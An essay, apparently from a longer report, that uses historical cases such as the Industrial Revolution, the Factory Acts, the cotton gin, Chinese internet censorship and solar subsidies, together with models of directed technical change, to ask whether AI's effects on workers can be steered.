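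On Myers's account, the law was still a cause of the change, because abortion was also a known procedure that legislators and judges had kept from women. But the pill is a poor example of deliberate steering. Many states lowered the age of majority because the voting age had just fallen to 18, amid complaints that men too young to vote were being sent to Vietnam. The timing therefore had little to do with contraception, which makes the comparison between states more convincing but also means that many legislators gave young women access to the pill largely without intending to.

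### When the technology can replace its user

Farm electricity, HIV drugs and the pill already existed, but an identifiable barrier kept some people from getting them, and an institution had the power to remove it. The REA could lend farmers the money for power lines, governments could let in generic drugs, and legislatures and courts could let young women decide for themselves whether to take the pill. Some uses of AI are similar. If a village clinic has no doctor and cannot afford a good diagnostic system, a health ministry can pay for the system.

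But in these cases the people who gained access were also the ones who benefited, and that need not be true of AI. Kitchens and Fishback mention that electricity let dairy farmers collect milk with half the labour. A farmer who milked his own cows kept that benefit, but a hired milker could lose his job. Kitchens and Fishback found no clear fall in hired labour where the REA lent more, so few farmhands seem to have lost their jobs this way in the 1930s.

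AI that can do whole jobs would put many more people in the milker's position. A free subscription is little help to a call-centre worker whose employer no longer needs people to answer the phones, and the cheaper the system is, the sooner the employer will replace her. She needs a share of the income the system produces, like the dividends some governments pay residents from oil revenue. She can't count on getting that share through wages, since most workers' wages rose little during the first decades of industrialisation in Britain.

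Sharing AI's income would also cost its owners more than wider access to electricity and medicines cost the power and drug companies. Utilities could sell wholesale electricity to the cooperatives, and most of the patients who gained access to medicines could not have afforded the drug companies' prices. Even so, the utilities sent people to farmers' meetings to raise fears about the loans, and the drug companies went to court. AI companies would have a much stronger reason to resist a rule requiring them to replace the wages of everyone their systems put out of work.

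## When has steering failed, come late or served the powerful?

British workers in the industrial revolution waited about two generations for their pay to grow as fast as their output. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimated that output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) grew by 12%. Real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages rose by 123%. Wages in 1900 were about 2.5 times their 1780 level, still behind output per worker, which was nearly 2.8 times its 1780 level.

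Some workers did far worse than the average. Mechanical spinning had made yarn cheap, which created well-paid work for people who wove it by hand at home. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that these handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, and attributes the fall to the power loom. But by the usual estimates Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820 and more than 200,000 handloom weavers, so much of the early fall probably came from war, disrupted trade and too many people entering a trade that was easy to learn. Power looms then kept their wages from ever recovering.

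### Why wages lagged

Allen argues that the machines held back wages indirectly. Mills and the towns around them needed a great deal of capital, and hiring more people was a poor substitute for it. Workers saved almost nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so investment could grow only if profits did. Capital's share of national income rose from about 20% to more than 40% by the middle of the 19th century, partly at the expense of labour's. By then the country had enough capital to match its technology, and wages began to rise with productivity.

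Population growth made the shortage of capital worse. When Allen reran his economic model without population growth, the pause disappeared, because there were fewer new workers to house and equip.

Other historians blame the pause on expensive food. The Napoleonic Wars and bad harvests raised the price of bread, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it high until 1846. Allen suspects that food prices were incidental, since his model reproduces the pause without them. That is a fairly weak reason to dismiss them, because a model can fit the figures and still leave out a real cause.

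Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks the pause was much milder. He corrects Allen's 46% to 39% and finds that labour's share of national income hardly fell. Workers spent their wages largely on food and rent, while much of what they made, such as cotton cloth, was getting cheaper. Their pay therefore bought little more, even though it remained a steady share of the value of what their employers sold. Profits took a larger share of national income, but at the expense of landlords. Two other teams estimate that real wages rose by 35% and 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their figures.

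According to Crafts, the main problem was that productivity grew slowly while the population grew fast. Real wages were only about 12% higher in 1820 than in 1770, but he calculates that in earlier centuries such population growth would have cut wages by about a quarter.

This dispute affects how much better institutions could have done. If Crafts is right, there was little extra income to share. If Allen is right, there was more, but paying it out as wages would have reduced investment unless somebody else saved. A government could have done some of this saving, for instance by taxing landlords and building houses and drains, but Parliament represented the landlords.

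### Machine breakers and factory inspectors

Textile workers asked for rules before they broke machines. In 1808 the House of Commons rejected a minimum wage for weavers, and the next year Parliament repealed old laws that restricted machinery in the wool trade. Acts of 1799 and 1800 had already made unions illegal.

In 1811 stocking makers in Nottinghamshire began smashing machines that employers used to replace skilled workers and cut pay. They called themselves followers of a mythical Ned Ludd, and the movement spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. The government sent about 12,000 troops, according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*. Parliament made machine breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. The stocking makers also appealed to Parliament again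 in 1812, but the Lords rejected a bill to regulate their trade after the Commons had passed it.

Farm labourers had slightly more success. Threshing grain by hand provided up to half of their winter income until farmers bought threshing machines. From 1830 to 1832 labourers took part in more than 3,000 riots, arson attacks and other incidents, known as the Swing riots. Courts passed 252 death sentences, though judges and ministers spared most of the condemned. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, found riots in 26% of parishes known to have threshing machines and 14% of those without. To check that the machines were the cause, they used the share of heavy clay soil in each parish, which affected how much wheat farmers grew. Wheat was the only crop that early machines threshed profitably, and parishes with less heavy clay had more machines and more riots.

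The working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* adds that farmers in the riot areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades. If so, the labourers changed what happened to them by frightening farmers away from the machines, but they got no share of what the machines produced.

Parliament was more willing to protect children. The Factory Acts began in 1802 and took 76 years to reach every trade.

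| Year | Who the Act covered | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Pauper apprentices in textile mills | 12 hours a day, no night work |
| 1819 | Children in cotton mills | Nobody under 9; 12 hours a day under 16 |
| 1833 | Children in most textile mills | Nobody under 9; 48 hours a week under 13; 12 hours a day from 13 to 18 |
| 1844 | Women and children in textile mills | 6½ hours a day under 13; 12 hours for women; fences around dangerous machines |
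| 1847 | Women and teenagers in textile mills | 10 hours a day (10½ from 1850) |
| 1867 | All factories with more than 50 workers | Existing limits |
| 1878 | All trades | Nobody under 10; half days from 10 to 14 |

The early Factory Acts had little effect because nobody enforced them. Local magistrates appointed visitors to inspect the mills, but these were often acquaintances of the owners, according to UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*. Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts* adds that the visitors rarely reported and that magistrates gradually stopped appointing them. The 1833 Act created the first paid inspectors, more than sixty years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill. According to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, four inspectors covered about 4,000 mills, and many owners evaded the law.

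The inspectors reported that the number of children under 13 in textile factories fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) questions whether the fall was real. It matches children in the records of two cotton firms to the 1851 census and finds that the census missed about a third of them. After correcting for this, it estimates that at least 58,000 children under 13 still worked in textiles in 1851. Other historians think the law mattered little for a different reason. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor* (Galbi, 1994) finds that children's share of the cotton workforce was already falling before 1833, as mills found more adults with factory experience.

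But these laws mostly shortened the working day, so a count of children is an incomplete measure of their effect. The children You and Tertzakian traced were "half-timers", who by law could work only six and a half hours a day and had to spend three in school. Their names survive because the law required the firms to keep age certificates and attendance registers. These were large firms, and one was known for its paternalism, so smaller mills may have complied less. In the better mills, at least, the Acts changed how children spent their day while the cotton industry kept growing, though by then a child who had started work in 1802 was middle-aged.

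### Did workers have to force their share?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology brings shared prosperity only under two conditions. The technology has to make employers want more workers, usually by creating new tasks and not just automating old ones. Workers also need enough power to claim part of the gain, through votes, unions or both. Otherwise a small elite chooses technologies that suit it and keeps the proceeds.

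Early industrial Britain is one of Acemoglu and Johnson's main examples. They point out that fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832 and that workers had no right to bargain collectively. Automation displaced many people in textiles, and few new kinds of work appeared before the railways of the 1830s. Conditions improved widely after about 1850, by which time both the work and the politics had changed.

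The dates fit the first condition better than the second. By Allen's figures, wages were catching up from about 1840, but most working men in the towns did not get the vote until 1867, most of those in the countryside did not get it until 1884, and unions had no secure legal status until 1871. Allen's model produces both the pause and the recovery without including votes or unions. Political power therefore probably doesn't explain when average wages started to rise. It better explains changes in working hours, safety and the treatment of children, because a shortage of capital did not force Parliament to neglect these for so long.

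Even there, the people outside the elite had help from within it. Mill workers had elected almost nobody in the Parliament that passed the ten-hour day in 1847. They had campaigned for the law for years, but they also had allies among landowners, many of whom resented the mill owners for helping to repeal the Corn Laws the year before. This division within the elite gave the workers an opportunity they could not have created by themselves.

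Caprettini's review, *D. Acemoglu and S. Johnson, Power and Progress* (2023), raises two other objections. Acemoglu and Johnson claim that societies could have chosen different technologies, but give few examples of the alternatives they rejected. And if elites impose their ideas, it is hard to see why some ideas that start on the margins, such as abolishing slavery, eventually win.

Despite these criticisms, much of the book's argument holds in a weaker form. Wages can rise without pressure from workers if employers have to compete for labour. The British case gives little support to the claim that workers always need power to gain from technology, but it suggests that people without power wait a long time for protection. If AI reduces employers' need for workers, competition for labour would no longer raise wages, and Acemoglu and Johnson's second condition would matter much more than it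 did in Britain.

### The cotton gin

The cotton gin separates cotton fibre from its seeds. The variety that grew across most of the American South had sticky seeds, and a person could clean only about a pound a day by hand. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 let one worker clean about fifty pounds a day. American cotton output rose from about 1.5 million pounds in 1790 to 36 million in 1800 and about 2 billion in 1859.

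The cotton gin saved labour in cleaning cotton, but no machine could yet pick it, so planters wanted many more people in the fields. In a free labour market this demand would have raised wages, as cheap yarn had done for the weavers. But American law treated the field workers as property, so the gain went to their owners. The price of a young enslaved man in New Orleans rose from roughly $500 around 1800 to about $1,800 in 1860.

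The enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. It was already rising before the cotton gin was invented in 1793, so the gin did not cause all of this growth. Its effect is clearer in where enslaved people lived. The census of 1800 counted about 3,500 enslaved people in the Mississippi Territory, which later became Mississippi and Alabama. By 1860 those two states held more than 870,000. Traders and migrating planters moved about a million people from the older slave states to the cotton frontier, often separating families.

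Governments made the expansion of slavery possible. In 1798 a congressman proposed banning slavery in the Mississippi Territory, as Congress had already done north of the Ohio River, but only twelve members supported him. Federal law helped owners recover people who escaped, and in the 1830s the government expelled Native nations from land that planters wanted.

What happened after abolition in 1865 is the best evidence that the gin didn't require slavery. The South had the same gins and much the same land, and by 1879 it grew more cotton than in 1859. The lives of the people who grew it changed, though less than they had hoped. Many became sharecroppers, who gave the landowner part of the crop, and debt and violence kept them poor. But they could keep their families together, and the economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimate that freed people worked about a third fewer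 hours per person than under slavery. The change in law explains much of the difference in how they lived.

The gin also appears in *Power and Progress*. A hostile Cato Institute review criticizes the book for relying on a "King Cotton" school of history, which treats slave-grown cotton as a foundation of American capitalism. Economic historians such as Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode reject that view, partly because cotton made up only about a twentieth of the American economy. They also attribute much of the growth in the amount of cotton each person picked to better seed. But these are objections to claims about the wealth of the whole country, and they don't refute the point that the law decided who gained from the gin.

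### The internet in China

The Chinese Communist Party still controls what most of the country's internet users read about politics, even though their number grew from 22.5 million at the end of 2000 to more than 1.1 billion at the end of 2024. In March 2000 President Bill Clinton had said that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail jelly to a wall, and many people agreed because anyone could publish online without an editor.

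The Chinese state controls the internet at several points. International traffic enters the country through a small number of gateways run by state companies, where filters block foreign sites. Every platform in China needs a licence and is liable for what its users post, so private companies do most of the censoring at their own expense. Users have to register under their real names.

The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied how China's censors choose what to remove. They collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 sites before the censors reached them, and found that about 13% later disappeared. In an experiment published in 2014, they opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts with randomly varied content. Posts about protests and other collective action were much more likely to disappear, even if they supported the government. Posts that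 merely criticised the government or its leaders were no more likely to disappear than posts that praised it.

King and his colleagues also set up their own Chinese social media site and asked the software company how to satisfy the authorities. The company recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

Researchers studying Chinese censorship concluded that the Communist Party tolerated complaints, which helped it see where officials were failing, but not anything that could bring crowds together. Their data come from the early 2010s, and censorship of criticism has become stricter under Xi Jinping. But the study shows that the Party could go beyond blocking the internet, by using it to learn about discontent while making it harder for discontented people to organise.

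People can get round China's internet filters with a virtual private network, but few do. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave a large group of students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. When Chen and Yang paid some students for a few months to answer quizzes about such news, many kept reading it after the payments stopped, and their political views changed. Censorship therefore depends as much on habit as on the filters. It sometimes fails, as in November 2022, when videos of protests against Covid lockdowns spread faster than censors could delete them.

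This case meets the test for steering at least as well as the Dutch roads case does. Taiwan has the same technology and mostly the same language, but its internet is largely uncensored and its citizens use it to organise against their government. The two political systems already differed, so censorship explains only part of the contrast. Control did not stop the technology from advancing, since China built some of the world's largest internet companies behind its filters. The Party wrote the rules and was their main beneficiary, while most Chinese users had no say in them.

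### What a collection of cases can prove

People who argue that technology can be steered tend to cite successes. The dockworkers' deal, the Dutch streets and the limits on nuclear weapons are well known partly because they worked. Failed attempts leave less to write about. In 1835, for example, the Commons rejected John Maxwell's bill to have local boards set weavers' wages, and few non-specialists have heard of the bill.

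Writing up successes more often than failures can badly distort the record. Suppose people made 100 serious attempts to steer technologies and 20 succeeded. If historians wrote up three-quarters of the successes but only a tenth of the failures, a reader would find 15 successes and 8 failures, and might conclude that steering works about two times in three, when the true rate is one in five. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the recorded cases show only that steering has sometimes worked, not how likely an attempt to steer AI is to succeed.

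A success also proves little unless it is compared, as the test for steering requires, with what would have happened otherwise. If children were leaving the mills anyway, Britain's Factory Acts achieved much less than a comparison with the mills of 1800 suggests.

The same caution applies to the conditions that successful cases share. Four recur:

- Organised leverage. The people who wanted a rule could impose costs on those who didn't. Dockworkers could close the ports, and the superpowers could withdraw their protection from allies that wanted the bomb.
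- A point of control. There was somewhere to apply the rule, such as a port, a patent office, a nuclear plant or an internet gateway.
- A visible harm. Voters could see dead children on Dutch roads and AIDS patients without medicine.
- Enough time. Campaigners could fail several times and try again before it was too late to matter.

Most of the failures lacked at least one of these conditions, which is some evidence that the conditions matter. The handloom weavers' poverty was plain to see, and Parliament held inquiries into it. But the weavers could not vote or legally strike, and they worked in thousands of scattered cottages, which inspectors could not have visited. By the time unions were legal and secure, their trade had almost disappeared. Children in the mills had even less power, but reformers took up their cause, and mills were easy to find and inspect. Everybody could see the harm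 to enslaved Americans, but their owners held the leverage, including extra seats in Congress because the Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population.

This pattern is only a reasonable guess, because the cases are few and none was chosen at random. German works councils and American farm loans fit it only loosely, since neither began with a public scandal over the technology.

The conditions for steering can also be met regardless of who benefits. China's rulers had leverage, points of control and time, and the harm they saw was a threat to themselves. Requiring a licence for every AI system would also create a point of control. An elected government could use it to protect workers or patients, and a later government could use it to decide what the systems may tell people about politics.

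## Can research be redirected without being slowed?

The dockworkers' union, the factory inspectors and the Dutch traffic engineers all dealt with machines that already existed. People can also intervene earlier, by changing which kinds of technology researchers work on rather than how much research they do. If this works for AI, the technology could improve as fast as before while developers build more tools that help workers and fewer that replace them. Economists call this directed technical change and have studied it most closely in energy.

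### Clean and dirty research

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, imagine an economy that makes everything from two inputs, one clean and one dirty, such as solar power and coal. The number of scientists is fixed. Each decides whether to improve clean machines or dirty ones by comparing the profits she can expect:

Πc / Πd = (ηc / ηd) × (pc / pd)^(1/(1 − α)) × (Lc / Ld) × (Ac / Ad)

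Here c and d stand for clean and dirty, and Π is the expected profit from research. The other symbols are:

- η, the chance that a research project succeeds.
- p, the price of the input. A better machine earns its inventor more if its product sells for more.
- L, the number of workers in the sector. They use the machines, so they determine the size of the market for new ones.
- A, how productive past research has made the sector's machines. Each invention improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage, and 10% of a good machine is worth more than 10% of a poor one.
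- α, roughly the share of income that goes to machines. At one third, the value that Acemoglu and colleagues use, the exponent on the price ratio is 1.5.

Higher prices draw scientists to the less advanced sector, whose product is scarcer, while past progress draws them to the more advanced one. If buyers can easily replace one sector's product with the other's, the advanced sector also has the larger market, and its market size and past progress together outweigh the effect of prices. The sector that starts ahead then attracts more research and extends its lead. Dirty machines start ahead, so all the scientists work on them.

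A temporary subsidy can reverse this. Suppose clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones, research is equally likely to succeed in either sector, and the elasticity of substitution (how readily buyers switch between the inputs when prices change) is 3. Clean research then earns about 40 cents for every dollar that dirty research earns. A subsidy that multiplies clean profits by slightly more than two and a half moves all the scientists into clean research. If they improve clean machines by 2% a year, the clean machines catch up with dirty ones in about 35 years. Clean research then pays better without the subsidy, so the government can end it.

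The scientists work as hard as before during those 35 years, but growth slows because they are improving the machines that produce the smaller share of output. In this example, output at first grows by about 0.6% a year instead of 1.4%. When the subsidy ends, the economy is about a quarter smaller than it would have been, leaving aside the pollution it has avoided. Its growth rate then recovers, but output never catches up with the level it would have reached without the subsidy.

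If the government starts ten years later, dirty machines will be further ahead, so the subsidy has to last 45 years and ends twenty years later than it would have. In one of Acemoglu and colleagues' scenarios, where the inputs are very close substitutes and the government cares almost as much about the future as about the present, a ten-year delay is as bad as losing 8.5% of consumption in every period. They also find that a carbon tax is a poor replacement for the research subsidy. In another scenario, a government that relied on the tax alone would have to set it 40 times higher at the start than one that used both.

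These results depend on two assumptions that are doubtful for AI. The first is that clean technology can replace dirty technology. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider research that only makes dirty machines less polluting, such as by adding chimney filters. The dirty machines then stay in use, so the subsidy has to be permanent, and it lowers long-run growth because scientists who work on filters are not raising output. The second assumption is that advances in one sector do little to help the other, as better coal plants do little to improve solar panels. The conclusions survive some spillover between the sectors. But if every advance helped both equally, the ratio of A's would never change, and scientists would go back to dirty research as soon as the subsidy ended.

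### Cars and solar panels

Inventors respond to prices. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study finding that air conditioners became cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable, and more energy-efficient after oil prices rose.

Aghion and another group of colleagues tested the theory on the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They sorted patents from 80 countries into clean ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and dirty ones, for combustion engines. Fuel taxes differ between countries and carmakers sell in different places, so the researchers could compare companies that faced different fuel prices in the same year. Companies facing 10% higher fuel prices filed about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. Companies that had done more clean research also did more of it later, as the theory predicts.

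The total number of patents may have fallen by about 2%. Dirty patents outnumbered clean ones by roughly three to one, so a 6% fall in dirty patents outweighs a 10% rise in clean ones. The overall decline is small compared with the change in direction, although patent counts give trivial and important inventions equal weight.

Solar power is a larger example. After inflation, the price of a solar panel fell by more than 99% between 1976 and 2019. Governments paid for much of the early research and later created a market. From 2000, a German law guaranteed people who installed panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, which was several times the ordinary price of electricity. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, built huge factories to meet the demand and learned to make panels more cheaply. By 2023, Germany paid owners of new rooftop systems about 8 cents, and in many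 sunny countries solar was the cheapest new source of electricity even without subsidies.

In *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (2018), Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed about 60% of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market. The larger market led companies to do more research and build bigger factories. The figure rests on the assumption that few people would have bought panels without those policies, which is plausible for most of the period, when solar electricity cost far more than electricity from coal.

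Solar power became cheap without the world giving up progress in fossil fuels. American companies learned to extract gas and oil from shale during the same years. But public support does not always make a technology cheap. Governments also spent heavily on nuclear power, and new reactors in the United States and France became more expensive. Solar manufacturers get a lot of practice because their factories make millions of identical panels, whereas a reactor is a huge construction project that engineers partly redesign each time.

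### What makes an invention good for workers

It is much harder to measure whether an invention is good for workers than to measure carbon, which can be taxed to discourage dirty energy. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) look for the properties that make an invention good for workers. Anton Korinek describes these properties more plainly in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*: whether the invention makes workers more productive or replaces them, how much of the value it creates goes to labour, how much more people buy when the product gets cheaper, and whether the affected workers are rich or poor.

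Whether a tool that doubles workers' productivity creates or removes jobs can depend on demand, which is easy to overlook. If a tool lets a hairdresser give twice as many haircuts in an hour, people will not get twice as many haircuts, so salons will need fewer hairdressers. If a tool halves the cost of building flats in a crowded city, developers may build more than twice as many and hire more builders.

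In a draft of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) also analyse how much of an economy's work machines should do. Suppose machines make up 40% of the economy's productive resources and people 60%. In their model, output is highest when machines perform 40% of all tasks, and workers then earn 60% of it. If machines perform only 30% of tasks, output falls by about 2% but total wages rise by 14%, because workers earn 70% of an output that is nearly as large. If machines perform only 20%, output is 9% lower than in the 40% case and wages are 22% higher. The reduction from 40% to 30% therefore raises wages by much more, relative to the output lost, than the reduction from 30% to 20%. The machines' owners bear the losses from both.

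A government could instead let output reach its maximum and give workers some of the owners' gains. Whether that is better depends on how much gets lost on the way. Suppose a government can encourage either of two innovations:

| | Owners | Workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation A | +12 | −2 | +10 |
| Innovation B | +4 | +3 | +7 |

If transfers cost nothing, A is better for everybody. The government takes 5 from the owners and gives it to the workers, who end up with 3, as they would under B. The owners keep 7 instead of 4.

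Real transfers lose some value because taxes discourage some work and investment, officials need salaries, and some of the money goes to people who lost nothing. Under A, the workers still need 5 to reach 3, and the owners would prefer B if they had to give up more than 8. So A remains better only if at least 62.5 cents of each taxed dollar reaches the workers. If 80 cents gets through, the government has to take 6.25 and the owners keep 5.75. If only 50 cents gets through, the government has to take 10 and the owners keep 2.

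This is why Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering technology is worth more when social safety nets are less efficient. The equations in Korinek and Stiglitz (2025), an earlier version of the paper, imply that a society should give up output for a more worker-friendly technology until the last dollar of output given up saves only a dollar in the cost of transfers. A country with an excellent welfare state should therefore give up almost nothing, while one that can barely collect taxes should give up more, though it may also be bad at steering research.

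As machines improve, the case for steering at first grows stronger, because workers fall further behind and would need larger and more wasteful transfers. But as human labour loses value, the choice of technology has less effect on wages. Suppose labour loses nine-tenths of its value, so that workers lose 0.2 under A and gain 0.3 under B, while the owners gain the same as before. Workers now need only 0.5 under A to match B, and the owners can still give up 8, so A is better if more than 6.25 cents of each dollar reaches the workers. They need a transfer in either case, because 0.3 is too little to live on. Beyond some threshold, therefore, a government should rely on redistribution. Korinek and Stiglitz add that research should then aim more at human well-being than at the productivity of labour.

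They do not say when AI will cross the threshold, and nobody knows. Korinek advises steering now to buy time, and using that time to build other ways of sharing income.

Steering need not reduce output, because companies do not always choose the most productive technology. Workers with rare skills can demand high pay. In the 2021 draft, companies therefore choose less specialised production methods that make workers easier to replace, even though these methods produce less. If an employer saves $100 in wages by installing a machine that lowers output by $30, the owners gain $70 and the economy loses $30. A policy that prevented this choice would help workers and raise output.

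### Tools for mechanics and electricians

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) think that companies are making many such choices with AI. They want more AI that makes human skills more valuable, and they use three imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance to show how AI can raise or lower that value. The first gives instructions so exact that anyone can follow them, so airlines no longer need trained mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults, but it also lets beginners compete with them. The third trains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft, a new trade in which they displace almost nobody.

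Acemoglu and colleagues call only the creation of new tasks clearly good for workers. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had jobs in specialties that did not exist in 1940, and they credit such new work with keeping labour's share of income from collapsing as machines took over old tasks. After 1980, though, much of the new work required a university education, so it did little to help the factory workers and clerks who had lost their jobs.

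Some of the examples Acemoglu and colleagues give are already in use. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, has a tool that suggests repairs to electricians and drafts maintenance reports, reportedly in half the time engineers took before. A Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that converts between speech and text, so that couriers with impaired hearing could phone customers. These couriers had received worse reviews than others with similar experience. With the chatbot they caught up with their colleagues and then did better, probably because they had spent more hours on the job. The evidence is much better for the couriers than for the electricians, because Acemoglu and colleagues have no data on how the repair tool affected wages.

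The nine proposals from Acemoglu and colleagues rely heavily on public money. American governments paid for 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending in 2023 and pay for nearly all schooling, so they could buy AI that supports nurses and teachers. Public money has helped spread technology before. About 10% of American hospitals kept electronic records in 2009, when Congress offered incentives to adopt them, and nearly all did within a decade. Acemoglu and colleagues also want research grants and prizes for AI that works well with people, more AI expertise in government, stricter antitrust enforcement and a tax system that stops favouring software over staff. Workers would get a say in how employers use AI and more control over the use of their expertise as training data. Looser licensing rules would let a nurse with a good AI tool do some of a doctor's work.

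The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, finds the idea of pro-worker AI confused. Expertise earns a high wage because it is scarce, he argues, so a tool that spreads expertise also lowers the wage it earns. Universal schooling lowered the wage advantage of the few people who could already read, yet nobody thinks it was bad for workers. Gans also doubts that anyone can predict how a tool will affect wages. He wants economists to identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution, before they recommend a remedy. He thinks most of the nine policies have no clear connection to such a failure.

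Much of this is right. The licensing proposal, for example, would help nurses at the expense of doctors, so it is hard to call it pro-worker or anti-worker. But employers' interest in making staff replaceable is a market failure of the kind Gans asks for, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that companies aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. This market failure is a good reason to give workers a say in technology and to remove tax advantages for machines, but a much weaker reason for antitrust action or government prizes.

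### Protection before danger

Redirecting research can also mean changing the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that societies try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. Bostrom thinks that if research continues, people will eventually develop every important capability that is possible, but that they can still influence which ones come first.

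Starting work on a defence a few years earlier can matter a great deal, even if AI develops at the same pace. Suppose that from 2032 AI will make it easy to design a dangerous virus, and that a network for detecting new viruses in sewage takes six years to build. A country that starts building in 2030 will face the threat for four years without the network. If it starts in 2026, the network will be ready by the time the threat appears.

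Jonas Sandbrink, Allan Dafoe and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish between safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less dangerous, defensive technologies, which limit the harm it can do to society, and substitutes, which offer similar benefits at less risk. Interpretability research is meant to make AI itself safer, the virus network is a defence, and solar power is a substitute for coal.

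According to the theory of directed technical change, temporary support is likely to be enough only for substitutes. Once solar panels are good enough, people buy them without a subsidy. A virus network is more like the filter on a chimney, because it has to keep up with the threat for as long as the threat exists, and most of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly argued in their climate paper that no private company would have a reason to research geoengineering, since everyone would share the benefit. Governments would therefore have to fund most defensive technology indefinitely. Safety research is partly an exception, because customers will pay for an AI system that does what they ask.

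Unlike building tools for workers, this kind of steering can succeed without changing what anyone else builds. A virus detector works whether or not the attacker also has excellent AI. But knowledge useful for defence is often useful for attack. A program that finds weaknesses in software helps the owner repair them and a thief exploit them, so it matters who gets it first.

### When the assistant can do the whole job

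An AI tool built to assist workers can later be used to replace them, whereas a coal plant cannot be turned into solar panels. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson admit that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology". One of their examples is Empowerment Companion, an assistant that tells cleaners which product removes a stain and checks the finished work by camera. They guess that it is technically similar to the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They cannot say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use it in the same way.

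They do have an answer to the claim that an AI that can advise an expert can also replace her. An AI that works alone has to be right nearly all the time, while an assistant can be useful even if it often makes mistakes, as long as somebody checks its work. Today's AI is flexible but unreliable, so they expect it to be better at assisting experts than at replacing them.

That protection lasts only until errors become so rare that checking for them costs more than it saves. Suppose a phone company's model drafts 1,000 replies to complaints a day. A clerk can check them for $1 each and catches every error, and an error that reaches a customer costs the company $20. If 10% of the drafts contain errors, sending them unchecked would cost $2,000, so the company pays $1,000 for the clerk. If the next model makes errors in 3% of drafts, sending them unchecked costs only $600, and the clerk loses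 her job. Checking stops saving money once the error rate falls below 5%, and nobody has to redesign the assistant to reach that point. If a mistake costs $2,000, as it might in a hospital's wiring, the threshold is 0.05%, and the human checker stays much longer.

The reply is good where mistakes have serious consequences, but elsewhere it depends on how fast AI improves. Acemoglu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that machines able to outperform people at most work were still distant. Relying on that is risky, given the rate of improvement METR reported in November.

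The same objection applies to new tasks. Past inventions created work for people because the machines of the time could not do it. If a general AI system can learn to service a spacecraft as quickly as an aircraft mechanic can, the new trade may never employ many people. Training data collected for an assistant can also be used to build a replacement. Schneider Electric's tool learned from engineers' reports, and a company could use the same reports to build a system that works without the engineers.

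In the climate model's terms, most progress in AI spills over. A better general AI model improves both the tool that advises the electrician and the tool that replaces her, so a temporary subsidy for the first would probably have little lasting effect. Robots may be an exception, because a machine that can rewire a building needs hands as well as a good model, and a country could put its research money into other equipment. But if companies elsewhere build the robots anyway, as the Mechanize founders expect them to do for cleaning rooms, this only delays their arrival.

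Redirecting research towards assistants is therefore a weak way to protect jobs permanently. It can still help for some years, which may be all a 58-year-old mechanic needs. To keep a worker in the job after the machine can work without her, somebody would have to regulate the method directly or keep paying for it.

### When redirecting slows the frontier

In the climate model, dirty technology stops improving once the scientists have left it, which is the goal when the technology is coal. The equivalent for AI would be to move researchers away from making the most advanced models more capable. This would slow the pace as defined here, even if the total amount of research stayed the same.

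Most of the proposals for workers would not slow frontier AI research. Designers of an assistant for electricians start from a finished model, which its developer can sell to them as readily as to a company that wants to replace its staff. The federal government spent about $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. Moving some of that to tools for teachers would hardly affect frontier research, where companies spend far more. A tax or ban on labour-replacing AI would slow frontier research only if it cost developers much of their income.

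Safety research inside the leading laboratories uses the same scarce people and computers as work on capabilities. Cotra's simple model of AI progress gives a rough estimate of how much shifting them to safety would slow progress. If a laboratory moved a tenth of its capabilities researchers and their experimental computing power to safety, its software would improve a tenth more slowly, while the computing power used for training would keep growing as before. Overall progress would slow by about 5% if software accounts for half of it, or 7.5% if software now accounts for three-quarters.

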